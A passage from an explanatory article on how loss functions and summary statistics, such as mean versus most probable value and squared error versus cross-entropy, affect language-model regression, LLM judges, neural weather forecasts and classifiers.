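The error fell by between 1% and 5% in all six comparisons, and fell least for the largest model. Lukasik and colleagues note that larger models sometimes have more concentrated distributions. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, the mean, the median and the most probable answer are almost the same, so choosing one over another makes little difference. The mean helped more at ranking sentence pairs by similarity, where it raised the largest model's score from 0.905 to 0.961, with 1 being perfect.

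These gains depend on how accurate the model's probabilities are. Lukasik and colleagues found that it helped to sharpen the distribution before averaging, which would be unnecessary if the probabilities were exactly right and the number of samples were unlimited.

Further training can reduce the problem, but the standard loss for it, cross-entropy, ignores the size of numerical errors. If the right answer is 0, putting 2% of the probability on 1,000 costs no more than putting it on 1, yet it moves the mean by 20 instead of 0.02. Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*, therefore train the model on the squared error of its mean,

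(y − Σ p(v)·v)²,

where y is the correct number and p(v) is the probability the model gives to the value v. Over several datasets and models, this consistently did better than cross-entropy training and than adding a separate numerical output to the model.

The new loss has a drawback, which follows from one of the paper's proofs. A model can produce any mean by assigning probability only to the smallest and largest possible values. On a scale from 0 to 5, it can predict 3 by giving 60% to 5 and 40% to 0, even if the true outcome is always 3. The squared error is zero, but the probabilities no longer describe how outcomes vary. Someone who later wanted the median would get 5 instead of 3. Cross-entropy preserves that information in principle, because it is smallest at the true distribution.

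Later, *TRACT* (2025) applied squared-error training to models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. *REAL* (2026) did the same with reinforcement learning, and proved that the best prediction is the mean outcome given both the input and the reasoning. Models with a separate numerical output remain a competing approach. *RELISH* (2026) presents one and compares it with both methods by Lukasik and colleagues.

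### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models to grade the answers of other models. Suppose the grading model gives one answer a 60% chance of deserving 4 points and a 40% chance of deserving 5. It gives another answer a 60% chance of 4 and a 40% chance of 3. The most probable grade is 4 for both, but the means are 4.4 and 3.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues for using the mean because taking the most probable grade discards this difference.

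Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the difference for four judges on two collections of answer pairs with known human preferences. A judge earned one point for favouring the answer that people preferred and half a point for a tie. Using the mean was more accurate than using the most probable grade in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges graded each answer separately from 1 to 9, without written reasoning, the results on the larger collection were:

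| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, most probable grade | 84.0% | 72.2% |
| Accuracy, mean rounded to a whole grade | 85.2% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy, mean | **88.0%** | **79.3%** |
| Ties under the most probable grade | 17% | 35% |
| Accuracy of the mean on those ties | 72% | 69% |

Most of the gain came from breaking ties. For Llama, 35% of the pairs would otherwise have been ties worth half a point each, and the mean scored an average of 0.69 on them. This accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 percentage points gained. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 3.7 of 4.0 points. Tie-breaking also explains why rounding the mean removed most of its advantage. The benefit therefore differs from the one in the star-rating example, because the mean keeps slight preferences that whole-number grades hide, whether or not anyone measures squared error.

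Asking a judge to explain its reasoning first often made the mean less useful. The judge then commits to one line of argument, and its grades spread out less. When the judges graded answers separately, dropping the explanation raised accuracy on the larger collection by an average of 6.5 points for the mean and 1.4 points for the most probable grade. But small models often needed the explanation when comparing two answers directly. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on the second collection fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, even with the mean.

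Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found, in *JudgeMoE*, that scores calculated from the whole distribution usually outperform single decoded grades. Combining the distributions of several judges, with different weights for each example, raised the rank correlation by an average of 0.039 over the strongest single judge, with gains in 12 of 16 comparisons. The best way to combine judges depended on the task and the available judges.

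### Smooth weather forecasts

Squared error has long dominated weather forecasting. Of the 63 forecasting papers that Gneiting counted in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review*, 58 used it. Many of the first successful neural weather models, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023), also trained on it. Their forecasts for several days ahead tend to look blurred, with weaker storms and less fine detail than real weather.

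A conditional mean has to be blurred when the location of a storm is uncertain. Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal probability. Forecasting 5 mm for both gives a total squared error of 50 whichever town is hit. Forecasting 10 mm for one town and none for the other gives an error of 0 if it is right and 200 if it is wrong, an average of 100. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because a misplaced storm counts as an error both where it was forecast and where it struck. The blurred forecast therefore has the lower average squared error, although it describes weather that cannot happen.

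Absolute error does not solve this problem. If the storm is equally likely to hit any of ten towns, minimizing squared error leads to a forecast of 1 mm in every town, while minimizing absolute error leads to a forecast of no rain in any of them.

Subich and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting Through a Modified Spherical Harmonic Loss Function*, trained GraphCast further with a modified loss. The loss separates errors in the position and strength of weather patterns at each spatial scale, so weakening a pattern no longer compensates for misplacing it. The finest scale at which the forecasts had realistic detail fell from about 1,250 km to 160 km, and predictions of tropical cyclone strength and extreme surface winds improved. Such a sharp forecast shows one plausible course of the weather and no longer estimates the mean.

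The alternative is to forecast a whole distribution. The model produces several forecasts from the same starting point, and training minimises the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½·E|X − X′|.

Here y is the actual weather, and X and X′ are two independent forecasts from the model. The first term rewards forecasts close to the outcome, and the second rewards variety. For one of the two towns, always forecasting 5 mm gives a CRPS of 5. Forecasting 0 and 10 mm equally often also gives a first term of 5, but the second term reduces the score to 2.5. The CRPS is also the Brier score for the event "at most t mm of rain", added up over every threshold t, so it rewards the true distribution.

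Lang and colleagues (2024) trained a model this way in *AIFS-CRPS*, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began regularly running an ensemble system based on it in July 2025. Alet and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful Joint Probabilistic Weather Forecasting from Marginals*, applied the CRPS to each location separately and found that the model still learned realistic relationships between locations. These systems differ from GraphCast in design as well as in loss, so comparing them with GraphCast does not isolate the effect of the loss, whereas the experiment by Subich and colleagues does.

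### Squared error in place of cross-entropy

Theory gives little reason to expect squared error and cross-entropy to perform very differently in classification. With enough data and a flexible model, minimizing either recovers the class probabilities, which identify the most probable class. Cross-entropy nevertheless became the standard for neural networks.

In *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy in Classification Tasks*, Hui and Belkin (2020) trained established networks for text, speech and images with squared error and with cross-entropy, keeping the published settings. Squared error did as well or better in most of the text and speech experiments, and cross-entropy did slightly better on images.

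To switch to squared error, Hui and Belkin removed the final softmax step, which turns scores into probabilities. For tasks with many classes, they also gave the correct class a larger weight and a larger target value. With 1,000 classes, a network that outputs 0 for every class already matches the target for 999 of them, so training with the ordinary squared error does little to raise the remaining output.

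In *Cut your Losses with Squentropy*, Hui, Belkin and Wright (2023) added the average squared error over the wrong classes to cross-entropy. In their experiments, the sum gave higher accuracy and better calibrated probabilities than cross-entropy or squared error alone.

Networks trained with different losses can reach similar accuracy but learn different internal representations. Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained image classifiers with a range of losses, many of which beat cross-entropy on the original task. But when they froze the networks and reused their internal representations for other image tasks, the networks trained with cross-entropy did substantially better. When they retrained every layer for the new task, the original loss made little difference.
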